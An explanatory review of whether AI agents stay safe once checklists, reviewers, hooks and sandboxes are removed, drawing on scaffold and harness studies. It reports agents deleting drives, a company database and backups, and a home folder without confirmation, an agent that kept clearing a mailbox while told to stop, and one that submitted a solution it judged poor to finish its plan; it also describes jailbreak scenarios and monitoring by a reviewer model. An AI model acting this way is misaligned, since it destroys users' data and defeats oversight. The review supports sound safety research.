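# Does an AI agent's safe behaviour survive when its checklists and scaffolds are removed?

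## What does it mean for an agent's safety to depend on its scaffold?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages, then reading the results and choosing its next step. Its scaffold is the software and text that developers put around the model, such as written instructions, compulsory steps, a second model that reviews the work, or rules that block certain commands. An agent's safety depends on its scaffold to the extent that the agent does more harm once the scaffold is removed. In many products, a user can remove part of the scaffold by changing a setting, so researchers have asked whether training can make the model behave safely unaided. Most of the evidence on training models to work without a scaffold concerns skill at tasks, and most of the evidence on trained-in safety concerns chatbots, so an answer for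 agents has to combine the two.

### A model, a harness and a full disk

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its weights, billions of numbers set by training, determine those probabilities and stay the same whatever software surrounds the model. The model only produces text, so an agent also needs a program that passes it a prompt, carries out the action it writes, returns the result and repeats. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes this loop as the most basic infrastructure of an agent. The harness is that program, together with the tools it offers and its management of the model's input. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) expresses the relation as Agent = Model + Harness.

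Writers use "scaffold" and "harness" loosely. *SIA* (2026) treats them as synonyms for the fixed part of an agent outside the weights. Others use "scaffold" for what exists before the run starts and "harness" for the software that executes it. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, this distinction doesn't hold in practice because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents as it runs. For questions of safety, it helps to use "scaffold" broadly, for anything that someone adds around the model at run time, even a single sentence of instruction, and to keep "harness" for the software. A model with no harness cannot act, so a "bare" agent is in practice a model in a minimal harness, perhaps one command-line tool and a short fixed prompt.

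Suppose a developer's laptop is nearly full and she asks an agent to free twenty gigabytes. The harness gives the model a command line, and her prompt contains a checklist: list the files before deleting them, confirm that a backup exists, and ask before deleting anything. The agent measures the folders, finds a large one called "old_builds", lists its contents, finds a copy on the backup drive, asks her, and deletes the folder when she agrees. The step-by-step record of everything the agent saw, wrote and did is the run's trajectory. In a worse trajectory, the same model deletes the folder as soon as it finds it, along with the only copy of last year's photographs.

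Something like the worse run has reportedly happened. According to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*, a developer asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a project's cache, and it erased his entire D: drive without asking for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's coding models, warns that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data.

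We can't say how safe the model in the laptop example is without specifying its scaffold. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent point about skill. It defines an agent's competence as the expected score of the whole assembly (model, harness, and reusable material such as memories and instructions) over a range of tasks, and notes that behaviour can change substantially with the harness while the model stays fixed. A violation rate is likewise a property of the whole assembly.

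### Informing, restructuring, enforcing

The developer's checklist is text that the model reads along with everything else in its context. It makes careful actions more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, calls an instruction the wrong tool for anything that absolutely must not happen, because the model will follow the rule most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains text planted to mislead it. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, and then the backups. The company's founder said there was no confirmation request, Euronews reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). According to Chandler (2026),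 in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had instructions against destructive commands, so the scaffold failed while it was in place.

A scaffold can also restructure the work. The harness might run the listing command itself and paste the result into the context before the model may propose a deletion, so that the model sees file names it might otherwise never have checked. Or a second model might read each proposed deletion. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of this kind in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed area where it may act freely, and a separate agent judges each action that would cross the boundary. The reviewer is separate because the main agent's training favours finishing the task,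 which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer has no task to finish. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, which included irreversible operations.

Enforcement controls which commands take effect without changing the model. In Claude Code, a developer can write a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed moment, to refuse any deletion the user hasn't approved. The model may still write the command, but the files aren't deleted. Anthropic explains that hooks ensure certain actions always happen, rather than relying on the model to choose them. The three roles overlap somewhat (Auto-review both restructures the work and blocks actions), but they differ in what happens when someone removes the scaffold.

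Removing the checklist takes away a reminder. This changes little if the model's weights already incline it to ask before deleting, but the model loses that habit if the checklist was its only source. Removing the forced listing also takes away evidence, so the model has to look up the file names on its own initiative, which training might teach it to do. A missing reviewer is harder to replace through training, which can make the model more careful but does not supply a separate judge with a different job.

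Removing a block doesn't change the model, so whatever the block was stopping it from doing now succeeds. With a perfect block in place, a reckless model and a careful one leave the same files on the disk and differ only in their logs of refused commands, so an evaluation has to count attempted violations as well as completed ones. Reinforcement learning researchers, who call such blocks shields, have studied whether an agent trained behind one learns to avoid the danger itself.

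Reports of lost files in July 2026 show how easily one can misread what happens when a block is removed. OpenAI had looked into a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 was deleting files unexpectedly. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, wrote in a statement reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026) that this happened most often with the sandbox and Auto-review both off. The model would try to redefine $HOME, the setting that gives the location of the user's personal folder, to make a temporary directory, and would then delete the personal folder by mistake. This could mean that the model is less careful without its sandbox, but it seems at least as likely that it makes the same mistake inside the sandbox, where the mistake does no harm and nobody reports it. Sottiaux gave no rates for either condition, and incident reports like these never include the number of runs in which nothing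 went wrong.

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment on agents that used software tools to handle transactions. Enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding rests on a single experiment. They prefer to measure the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without a violation. That measure is sound even if the finding does not hold up, because an agent can avoid violations by refusing to act and still fail its task.

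### Why anyone takes the scaffold away

Scaffolds make an agent more expensive to run. Every line of a permanently loaded instruction file uses tokens in every session, whether or not it is relevant, and weakens the model's adherence to the lines that matter. Anthropic advises keeping such files under 200 lines. A reviewing model requires additional calls. A developer therefore has a reason to shorten a long safety checklist even if she never doubts its value.

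The same model weights also end up in many products, with harnesses that the model's developer did not write. To stop its coding model from overwriting users' work, OpenAI both trained the model and added prompting to its own command-line program. A company that puts the model into different software gets the training but not the prompting. Instructions can also be lost within a single product. Anthropic warns that installing a custom output style in Claude Code removes, by default, the standard instructions about security concerns and about running tests before declaring work complete. Downloadable weights are a more extreme case, because whoever downloads them gets only the weights and chooses everything else.

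People also skip steps. Users who tire of approval requests switch Codex to its Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no rules, or write exceptions so broad that they remove most of the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a computer can do. Their remedy was Auto-review, under which Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

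A safety instruction can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Summer Yue, whose account Willison quotes, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. Her inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation (condensed the earlier text to make room), and her instruction was lost. The agent kept clearing the mailbox while she told it to stop.

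### Three ways of changing the weights

Once an agent's scaffold is removed, anything the scaffold contributed has to come from the model's weights. Projects such as Harness-Zero try to train a harness's gains into the weights so that the harness is no longer needed. Developers have three main methods for this kind of training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The developer could run her agent on many full disks with the checklist in the prompt, keep the trajectories in which it listed, confirmed and asked, and cut the checklist out of the recorded text. She would then adjust the weights to make each token of those runs more probable, so every token provides a training signal. The drawback, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, is that the student learns in situations its teacher tends to reach, not those it reaches itself. Here the teacher is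 the agent with the checklist. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, such as starting in the wrong folder, it ends up in a situation the examples don't cover, and its errors compound. The problem grows with the length of the run, so it is serious for agents, whose runs are often long.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries to free the disk space and a grader rewards the result, with a high score if the space is free and nothing of value is missing. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring runs more probable. The model now learns from its own mistakes, because it produced the runs, but one score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Thinking Machines compare this to learning chess from wins and losses alone. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a problem similar to the disk one. During training, a simulated user made conflicting edits while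 GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher gives to each next token. The teacher may be a larger model or the same model given the checklist. In the notation of *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), the teacher predicts with π_T(· | h, u, g), where h is the history of the run, u is the part of the current action already written, and g is guidance that only the teacher sees. The student predicts with π_θ(· | h, u). Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's until, ideally, the student acts as though it had read g. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the runs and the teacher grades each token, so the student learns from situations that its own actions lead to. Thinking Machines cite results from the team behind the Qwen3 models on a test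 of mathematics, not safety. The score was 74.4% after on-policy distillation, which took 1,800 hours of processor time, and 67.6% after reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 hours.

### Four measurements and a ratio

Suppose the developer has trained her model and wants to know whether she can drop the checklist. She has to test the original and trained models, each with and without the checklist, on the same tasks and in the same minimal harness. The invented figures below show the share of runs in which the agent deletes something it should not.

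| | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 5% |
| Trained model | 10% | 4% |

Retention is the share of the scaffold's benefit that the trained model keeps when the scaffold is gone:

retention = (trained without scaffold − original without scaffold) / (original with scaffold − original without scaffold)

The formula is written for scores where higher is better. For violation rates, we can reverse the order of subtraction in the numerator and denominator, which leaves the value unchanged and makes both differences positive when training and the scaffold each help. Here that gives (30 − 10) / (30 − 5) = 0.8, so training has preserved four fifths of the checklist's effect. A value of 0 means that training preserved none of the effect, and a negative value means that the trained model does worse than the original model did without the checklist. A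 value above 1 means that the trained model without the checklist does better than the original model with it.

Calculating retention requires the original model's violation rate without the checklist, as well as its rate with the checklist (5%) and the trained model's rate without it (10%). If the original's rate without the checklist were only 12%, retention would be (12 − 10) / (12 − 5), or about 0.29, and the training would have achieved very little. The formula leaves out the trained model's rate with the checklist, but that rate matters to a developer who intends to keep the checklist as a second line of defence. A rate of 4% would mean that the training and the checklist still work together, but at 12% she would have to suspect that training had damaged the model's ability to use instructions.

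When a scaffold hardly helps, the ratio's denominator is close to zero and the result is noise. Even in the invented example, with 100 runs for each of the three figures, the 95% margin around 0.8 runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1, or from half the benefit to all of it. A high ratio also doesn't prove that using scaffolded runs made the difference, since fine-tuning on any set of competent runs might have lowered the violation rate. Training another copy of the model on runs recorded without the checklist and comparing the results would test this.

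### How much do clean runs prove?

A violation rate of 30% is easy to measure, but the failures people most want to exclude are rare, and showing that a rate is low takes many runs. Let p be the true chance of a violation in any one run. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make that result even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

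Three hundred runs without a bad deletion are still consistent with a true rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent that cleans ten thousand disks a day would destroy something on a hundred of them. Lowering the bound to one in ten thousand takes 30,000 runs without a bad deletion, drawn independently from the situations the agent will meet. If all 300 runs use copies of one laptop, the developer learns mostly how the agent behaves on that laptop.

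A hook that refuses every unapproved deletion is easier to vouch for than a trained habit. An engineer can read its few lines and establish what they stop without running the agent, although the hook covers only the commands its author foresaw. Nobody can yet verify a trained habit by reading the model's weights. A developer who replaces the hook with training loses a rule she could inspect and has to estimate how often the agent fails, which takes many runs when failures are rare.

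## How much does the harness change what the same model can do?

Researchers measure what a harness contributes by holding the model fixed and changing the harness. Many did this in 2026, mostly with coding agents, and their results concern skill at tasks, not safety. The score differences they report range from undetectable to tens of points, depending on the model, the task and the method of comparison.

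### Leaderboard gaps and the rerun test

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, when run in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that never trims or summarises the history. It scored 49.6% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, 2026). Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *Beyond the Model*, using the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source projects. A single model's scores differed by 19.4 points between its best and worst harnesses, nearly as much as the 22.8-point difference between Claude models in one harness.

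Leaderboard scores come from different teams and usually from a single run each. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore tested whether swapping the harness changes a score more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both for a swap and for a rerun. They also ran four of the models on 447 easier tasks. The pass rates for those tasks are below in per cent, with a second number where Liu and Han repeated the run. The Opus figures cover only the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed.

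| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7, 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5, 70.3 |
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7, 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9, 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Averaged over these models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points. The larger gaps occur with particular pairings of harness and model. OpenCode trails by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han link this deficit to replies cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode leads mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Some published gaps also reflect the quality of the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which five harnesses span 27.4 points on one model, and one of them scores 19.1% with a minimal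 adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between these commercial harnesses and the general ones METR normally uses, though sceptics had suspected that the commercial products would do much better. METR compared them by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. When METR resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a plain loop of acting and reading the result, in 50.7% of samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, where extra model calls propose and rate several actions before one runs, in only 14.5% of samples.

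On bug repair, a capable model loses few points of pass rate with a minimal harness, so an evaluator can test it with almost no scaffolding and without much loss of performance. The choice of harness affects token use far more. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the harness changed the pass rate by 0 to 8 points and the tokens used per solved task by a factor of 40.

### Unfamiliar games

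Models may have had a lot of practice at bug repair. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The baseline agent ran on Codex with the instruction "Continue working until you have completed your task." The Stop-and-report variant replaced that sentence with an instruction to continue while confident, and to stop and report any problem or doubt. Nobody read the reports, and a script answered each one with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the game's description if needed.

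Rodionov then made one change to Stop-and-report, having the script restart the level after a "game over" instead of letting the model decide when to restart. The last agent used a scaffold built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, which sorted observations by level and attempt, managed restarts, and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. The scores are percentages that combine how many levels the agent completed with how few moves it used.

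| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted restart | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, xhigh | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, max | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The scripted restart gave the agents no new information, because the game description they all received already included the rule to restart after a "game over" and avoid restarting otherwise. It still closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised scaffold. Apparently the models could read the rule and had the means to follow it, but did better when a script carried it out for them. Rodionov can't rule out that the better agents did better simply because they did more computing. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent's token cost was almost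 seven times the baseline's, and the study did not compare agents at equal cost.

Stop-and-report also raised the mean score in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with keys and treasure, even though Rodionov had developed it on the other games. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its effect ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no consistent direction.

In half of the AGI Maze comparisons, the agent first played seven tutorial mazes. GPT-5.5 did worse after the tutorials every time, by 2 to 9 points. GPT-5.6-sol gained about 2 points at xhigh effort, while at max effort one variant gained slightly and the other lost slightly. Rodionov did not isolate the cause. The tutorials came with a map showing every wall, whereas the scored maze hid its walls, so the agent may have practised planning a route when it needed to practise exploring. Or the seven finished mazes in the conversation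 may have distracted the agent, and the stronger model may have coped with this better.

### Where the gains come from

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, and the fit between particular models and harnesses for another 12%; the rest was variation between runs. On the calculation and record-search tasks, the harness mainly affected whether the agent delivered an answer. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points between harnesses, while scores on the questions that every harness answered differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. One harness, ZeroClaw, checks that the agent has submitted something, and this check raised one model's score on record search from 0.42 to 0.51.

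Wang and colleagues also built a harness with parts they could switch off one at a time, and gave it a small context so that memory would matter. Without summaries of older history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B overflowed its context in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Without a plan in view, GPT-OSS-120B stopped sooner. Its median browser run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its success rate fell from 18% to roughly zero.

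Hu and colleagues instead added parts to mini-SWE-agent. They tested it on ProgramBench, where an agent recreates a whole program after experimenting with a working copy. With Qwen3.7-Max, dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points, and specialised helpers (extra model calls that probe the original, compare outputs and review the submission) added 5.9. When recreating a calendar program, the bare agent tried the original three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. In the full harness it made 45 trials and passed 75%. On another program the bare agent made 133 trials and passed 25%, while in the full harness it made 43 and passed 68%. The bare agent could have run the right experiments in both cases, but it stopped too early in one and made many trials to little effect in the other. This kind of procedure is a good candidate for training into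 the model's weights, but better habits can only delay a context overflow.

### When a harness gets in the way

A long list of tools uses tokens at every step, so some harnesses hide the tools behind a search function, but this can cause more trouble than the long list did. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models found a tool through search and then called it directly by name, and the harness rejected the call because it required a special command. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this happened in 95 of 96 runs on the calculation tasks and tripled the token use. Switching off tool search in Hermes, a product harness, raised the same model's score from 0.17 to 0.50 on a dozen browser tasks.

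Summarising the history rescued the browser runs but lowered scores on ProgramBench by 4.9 points with one model and 3.9 with another. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lost detail, since an agent recreating a program needs the exact requirements and the state of its debugging long after it first saw them.

Plans can also backfire. METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick items off a list. This is only one anecdote, but it should worry anyone who relies on a safety checklist, because an agent could complete every item without achieving the checklist's purpose.

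Other parts of a harness may compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Liu and Han cite Fan and colleagues, who found that capable models do as well with only a command line as with a richer set of tools, and at lower cost. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model and found that token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score.

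### Do better models need less harness?

On bug repair, a fuller harness mostly helps less as the model gets stronger. Hu and colleagues found that the lead of OpenHands, a fuller coding harness, over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. The trend was less consistent across the DeepSeek models. OpenCode did little for the weakest, helped those in the middle, and led by 0.6 points with the strongest.

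The trend was reversed on ProgramBench, where only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7, but weaker models could not make use of the added complexity. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models specifically on bug repair, which would make the harness seem redundant for that task sooner than for others.

Rodionov's results can support different conclusions depending on how the specialised scaffold's benefit is measured. Its lead over Stop-and-report fell from 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 7 with GPT-5.6-sol at max. But the latter already scored 91 with Stop-and-report, which left little room for improvement. Measured as a share of the points still missing from 100, the scaffold's benefit rose from 28% in the weakest configuration to 76% in the strongest. The lead therefore shrank at least partly because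 scores were near the ceiling. The same effect may hide differences between harnesses on the easier bug repairs, where Opus 5.5 scored above 93% in every harness.

A harness can also handle so much of the procedure that model size hardly affects success. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, used failed runs to write recurring decisions, such as when to retry or stop, into the harness's code. With this harness, success on WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on websites, stayed near 45% for models from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. An ordinary tool-calling agent with the smallest model succeeded on 6.7% of the tasks.

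There is less evidence for tasks that depend on knowledge. A harness can't give a model facts it lacks unless it also provides somewhere to look them up. The medical results fit this, since the harnesses differed much more in delivering answers than in getting them right, but those tasks tested calculation and search more than recall. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared Claude Code with Codex on four models and found that the better harness depended on both the model and the field. I expect the gap to close first on procedures that models have been trained on heavily, and last on long, unfamiliar ones.

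### Training in several harnesses at once

A developer who wants a model's skill not to depend on the harness might train it in many harnesses. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on successful runs and then applied reinforcement learning to 5,543 recorded runs from four harnesses. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified in those four harnesses and in a minimal one not used in training.

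In this kind of training, a run earns a reward r of 1 if it fixes the bug and 0 if it doesn't. Its advantage is A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in a comparison group. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the run's actions. Le and colleagues tried grouping runs separately by harness and pooling them across harnesses. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed in OpenHands and all four fail in Aider, another coding harness. If each harness forms its own group, every reward equals its group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If the harnesses share a group, μ and σ are both 0.5, so the OpenHands runs get +1 and the Aider runs get −1. Pooling gives the model more to learn from, but some of what it learns may be habits that work only in OpenHands.

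Neither grouping raised the solve rate much. The average across the four training harnesses rose by 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooled ones, and the larger gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the minimal harness, with eight attempts per task, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13. The solve rate varied more between harnesses, from an average of 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points.

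This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the gain was just 0.77 points to begin with. The test in the minimal harness could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more, so it would probably have missed the gain even if all of it had carried over. Le and colleagues also didn't train a model in a single harness for comparison, so they can't say whether training in a variety of harnesses helped.

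Their finding about behaviour is more robust. They used a standard measure of distance between distributions to compare how often the agent searched, read, edited and tested. The smallest difference between two harnesses was at least 59 times the largest difference that pooled reinforcement learning made within one harness. How often an agent tests its work depends heavily on the software around it, so a developer who sees a careful habit in one harness has to measure it again in another.

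More intensive training can make a model dependent on its harness. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on one harness's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a model in many small harnesses built from interchangeable parts to avoid this dependence. It describes production harnesses as a poor fit for reinforcement learning, partly because they surround the model with safeguards and steer it with many instructions.

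## How much of an agent's measured safety comes from its scaffold?

On bug repair, a capable model scores about the same in a minimal harness as in a full one. The effect on safety scores varies more. Researchers have measured safety by putting chatbot test questions through a scaffold and by recording what models do with tools in simulated workplaces. Most scaffolds barely change the average score on the test questions, but in the simulated workplaces a few sentences of instruction can change how often a model misuses its tools by more than 40 percentage points. None of the studies trained a model to work without its scaffold.

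### Chatbot questions in three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on the same questions, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA asks about things people commonly get wrong. In the sycophancy questions, a user reveals their views before asking for the model's opinion, and the model scores if its answer doesn't cater to those views. The fourth benchmark mixes 125 requests that a model should refuse with 375 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous, and a second model judges the responses.

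One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. Another added a critic, which was the same model instructed to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model could then revise its answer once. The last, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls ("workers"), and combined the answers in a final call (the "reducer"). The figures below are the percentage of responses that counted as safe.

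| | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 64.2 |
| Sycophancy questions | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat effects within 2 points as negligible, and the effects of both ReAct and the critic fell within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

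The ReAct result provides little evidence about agents, because only 3,517 of 14,441 ReAct runs included a tool call, and without one the loop ended after a single reply. The critic's average effect was small, but on BBQ passages that contained the answer, it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. On passages that didn't, accuracy rose slightly.

A further experiment by Gringras suggests why. It kept the number of model calls fixed and changed only the wording of the review instructions. A mild review moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. An aggressive search for bias lowered it in all six, by between 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2). On passages that contained the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. However, an aggressive search for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA. Adding a stern safety check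 may therefore make an agent flag problems that don't exist, which would raise its score on a benchmark that rewards caution.

### How map-reduce hides the answer options

Suppose a benchmark has a multiple-choice question about what happens to swallowed chewing gum, and one of the four options is that it stays in the stomach for seven years. The map-reduce scaffold passes the question and its options to a first call, which might write two sub-questions, one about how the stomach handles gum and one about how long food stays there. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, without the options, so it answers an open question in prose. The reducer then receives the original question, the four options and the workers' prose, and has to pick a letter.

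Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 such runs. Markers of answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first call and 75 of those to the reducer, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

To find out how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. The last column gives the share of map-reduce's loss that the added options recovered, a ratio of the same form as retention.

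| Model | Direct: safe answers of 200 | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

These shares are rough (the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 is 4% to 67%). The experiment also changed more than the format, because the new prompt told the workers to consider the options. Even so, for most of these models, a large part of the apparent loss of safety came from a scaffold that distorted the test question.

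Question format can change safety scores even without a scaffold. Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, BBQ scores from 94.3% to 99.2%, and TruthfulQA scores from 79.3% to 85.0%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect the scoring as well as the format.

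Open questions made the models look safer, yet map-reduce, which gives its workers open questions, made most of them look less safe. The drop may occur when the reducer has to turn the workers' prose back into one of the options, though no experiment isolated that step. Longer reasoning isn't the cause. Reasoning step by step with the options in view changed the models' scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same 200 questions.

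### The same scaffold, opposite effects

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points. Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, so a developer who relied on the average would have misjudged the effect on both models.

To look for an explanation, Gringras checked whether the first call carried the user's politics, values or stated opinions into the sub-questions. Opus 4.6 carried them over in 50.4% of cases and Llama 4 in 25.8%. When the sub-questions mentioned such views, Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. The figures for Llama were 12.4% and 35.8%. The pattern makes sense, because a worker that doesn't see the user's views can't adjust its answer to match them. But Gringras found it after the fact, and the questions in which the user's politics surfaced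 may have been harder to resist. Llama 4 also started so low that it had far more room to rise than to fall.

These benchmarks score a model's answers and give it nothing to delete, send or look up. A model can give a safe answer and still take an unsafe action.

### A paragraph of safety instructions

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for jobs in six fields, such as a search over patient records or a store of production passwords. In most runs, a user asked for data that the field's rules forbid. Five of the seven forbidden scenarios in each field included a jailbreak, a prompt written to get the model to break its rules, and the other two asked directly. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including some with permitted requests as controls.

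Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral one told the model to help using the available tools. The safety-reinforced prompt added a short paragraph that amounts to a checklist. It told the model to verify before each call that the action was authorised and fit the role, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to explain a refusal instead of calling the tool. The tool-encouraging prompt told the model to call the relevant tools before answering and to use all of them. The table gives the percentage of forbidden scenarios in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

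| Model | Tool-encouraging | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 | 80 | 95 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 31 | 73 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24 | 33 | 57 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50 | 21 | 38 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 30 | 64 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15 | 23 | 60 | 45 |

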